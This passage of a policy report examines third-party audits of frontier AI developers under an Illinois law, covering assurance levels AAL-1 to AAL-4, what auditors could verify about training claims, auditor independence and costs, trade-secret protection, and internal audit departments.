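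| Level | What the auditor assumes about the company | Main access | Length and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Its statements are largely true | Queries to several versions of one system, its chain of thought, written statements about training | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | It is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are representative | Samples of training and test logs, part of the training data, internal documents, interviews across the company | Months; $1 million or more |
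| AAL-3 (high) | It may hide things, but it cannot defeat the monitoring | All weights, training data and detailed logs, continuous monitoring, any relevant employee or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | It may try to cheat with great skill and resources | All of the above, tamper-evident records across its computers, short-notice inspections, several audit teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

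The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. An Illinois auditor would examine internal documents and controls, as an AAL-2 auditor would, but would not have to test models or reproduce the company's results.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. At AAL-3, auditors have to track a company's computing power closely enough to notice a major undisclosed training run, and they need cryptographic records of how the company trained each model. No such method yet works at the scale of a frontier training run. An AAL-4 audit also has to withstand a company that tampers with its own hardware, so auditors might have to take sample chips apart. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be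 ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

### What an auditor could vouch for at each level

Brundage and colleagues do not work through particular claims about training, but the access at each level suggests what an auditor could confirm.

A company might claim that training never rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning. At AAL-1, the auditor can only pass on the company's assurance, and Anthropic's errors show that such an assurance can be honest and wrong. At AAL-2, the auditor could check a random sample of 3,000 grader inputs. If none contained the reasoning and the logs were complete, the auditor could be 95% confident that graders saw it in no more than about 0.1% of episodes. The auditor would need AAL-3 to vouch that this never happened, because software could then search every input and monitoring could expose unlogged training runs.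 The auditor would also have to check the older models whose transcripts the company used in training.

Verifying a claim that a company used no unlicensed data also requires AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor who traced 3,000 random documents to valid licences could rule out that more than 0.1% of the documents were unlicensed. But in a training set of 155 million documents, like the one estimated earlier for a 13-billion-parameter model, that would still allow up to 155,000 unlicensed documents. An AAL-3 auditor could check the whole dataset against purchase and licence records, which are necessary because the text alone doesn't show whether a document was licensed. Even an AAL-4 audit would not establish that everyone who sold a licence owned the rights.

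The hardest claim to confirm is that the company has disclosed every failed evaluation. An AAL-2 auditor can compare published scores with test logs and ask staff about missing results. This should catch a careless company, or one that left its worst results out of a report but not out of its logs. A company that deletes a log is harder to catch, because a test uses so little computing power. A test with 500 questions and 10,000 tokens per answer uses

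500 × 10,000 = 5,000,000 tokens

or one two-millionth of the total that Redwood's reviewer guessed for GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning. Monitoring designed to reveal major training runs could easily miss the test. An AAL-3 auditor might still find it in internal messages or hear about it in an interview. Only AAL-4 aims to detect small hidden jobs directly.

For this third claim, the auditor also has to know what counted as a failure. Brundage and colleagues recommend setting the measures and criteria for audit tests before anyone knows the results. If developers did the same for their own tests, they could not call a bad score a pass afterwards.

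### Objections to compulsory audits

Several trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the Illinois requirement because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Malackowski and Malackowski, who both help run an AI assurance company, agree in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that the Act describes "a profession that does not exist". Accounting firms can check an organisation against written rules but have not yet built expertise in frontier models into their methods. AI evaluation organisations have that expertise but test models instead of certifying compliance.

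Malackowski and Malackowski nevertheless support the law, because they expect the profession to develop in response to demand. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894, when electrical faults were burning down buildings. They also think that research ties with developers would disqualify many evaluation organisations. The Act bars only financial interests, so a research tie would disqualify an organisation only if it involved one. It is less clear whether free access to models would count, such as the $400,000 worth that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack received from OpenAI.

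In reply to the trade groups, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says that the delay until 2028 leaves time to prepare. Other states have started preparing for third-party audits. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that California has adopted measures to develop audit standards and register auditors, and that Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

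The way auditors are paid is a more serious problem. The Act bars a company from paying more for a favourable report, but the company chooses its auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may soften their findings to keep a client, and point to Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop huge frauds. Elsewhere, regulators and professional bodies have treated a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%, and there may not be that many.

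At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. Illinois already charges large developers a fee to cover administration of the Act. The legislature could extend that fee to pay for audits and let the state choose the auditors, which would remove most of the conflict of interest.

An audit can also become a formality if the framework's promises are vague. The NYU Stern Center points out that an auditor has nothing to check when a framework says "we may also solicit external expert input." The Act may encourage such wording because it fines companies for breaking their own frameworks. A company could break a promise to test monthly, but probably not a promise to test "where appropriate." Companies have to publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days, so the public could notice if one weakened its promises,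 but that does not help if the promises were vague from the start. The NYU Stern Center therefore wants other states to set standards for the frameworks themselves. Until they do, a clean audit report could mislead readers who take it as evidence that a model is safe.

An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost the smallest company the Act covers 0.2% of its revenue, which looks manageable. The company's staff would also have to spend time answering questions and finding records. But the largest possible fine for a first violation is also $1 million, so that fine gives a company little financial reason to pay for a thorough audit.

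Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets. The Act lets companies require auditors to read documents on site without taking notes or copies. For tests of a finished model, technology can offer stronger protection. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 report by the institute AVERI on its evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluation used trusted hardware to keep both the model's weights and the test questions secret, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. An auditor might one day search training logs in the same way and take away only the counts. AVERI's pilot did not test this, so audits of training still depend mainly on supervised access and confidentiality agreements.

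### Internal audit and the industry's view

An annual outside audit can also come too late. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major model releases, so a developer could release three models between audits. They propose that developers also set up internal audit departments, which are standard in banks and listed companies. These departments check the company's controls and report directly to the board, not to the managers whose work they review. Their staff can work continuously and see sensitive material with less risk of leaks. At Anthropic or OpenAI, internal auditors could have sampled grader inputs every week.

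Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance. Findings about models go out of date fastest, because models and methods of attack change quickly. Governance changes slowly and is cheaper to audit. Gomez and colleagues favour teams that combine a chief auditor inside the company with outside specialists, whose access to sensitive information would depend on their role.

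Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on it alone. But an internal audit department could make outside audits more useful by making sure the company keeps complete records and finding errors while staff can still correct them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, likewise sees outside assessment as an addition to internal work. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives it three purposes:

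- to confirm the developer's own assessments, by repeating tests or reviewing the methods and reasoning
- to test the model with different methods
- to supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks

The first of these comes closest to a process audit. An assessor who repeats a test may find a scoring error, or that small changes to the questions alter the result. The Forum cautions that repeating tests takes a lot of time and computing power, that some tests reveal company secrets, and that few organisations can do the work well. It also notes that results are hard to compare because technical standards are lacking.

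These constraints are real, but the Forum's report covers tests of models and safeguards and explicitly excludes broader audits and legal compliance. Under the practice it describes, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look. The industry does not agree on whether outside assessment should remain voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois law.
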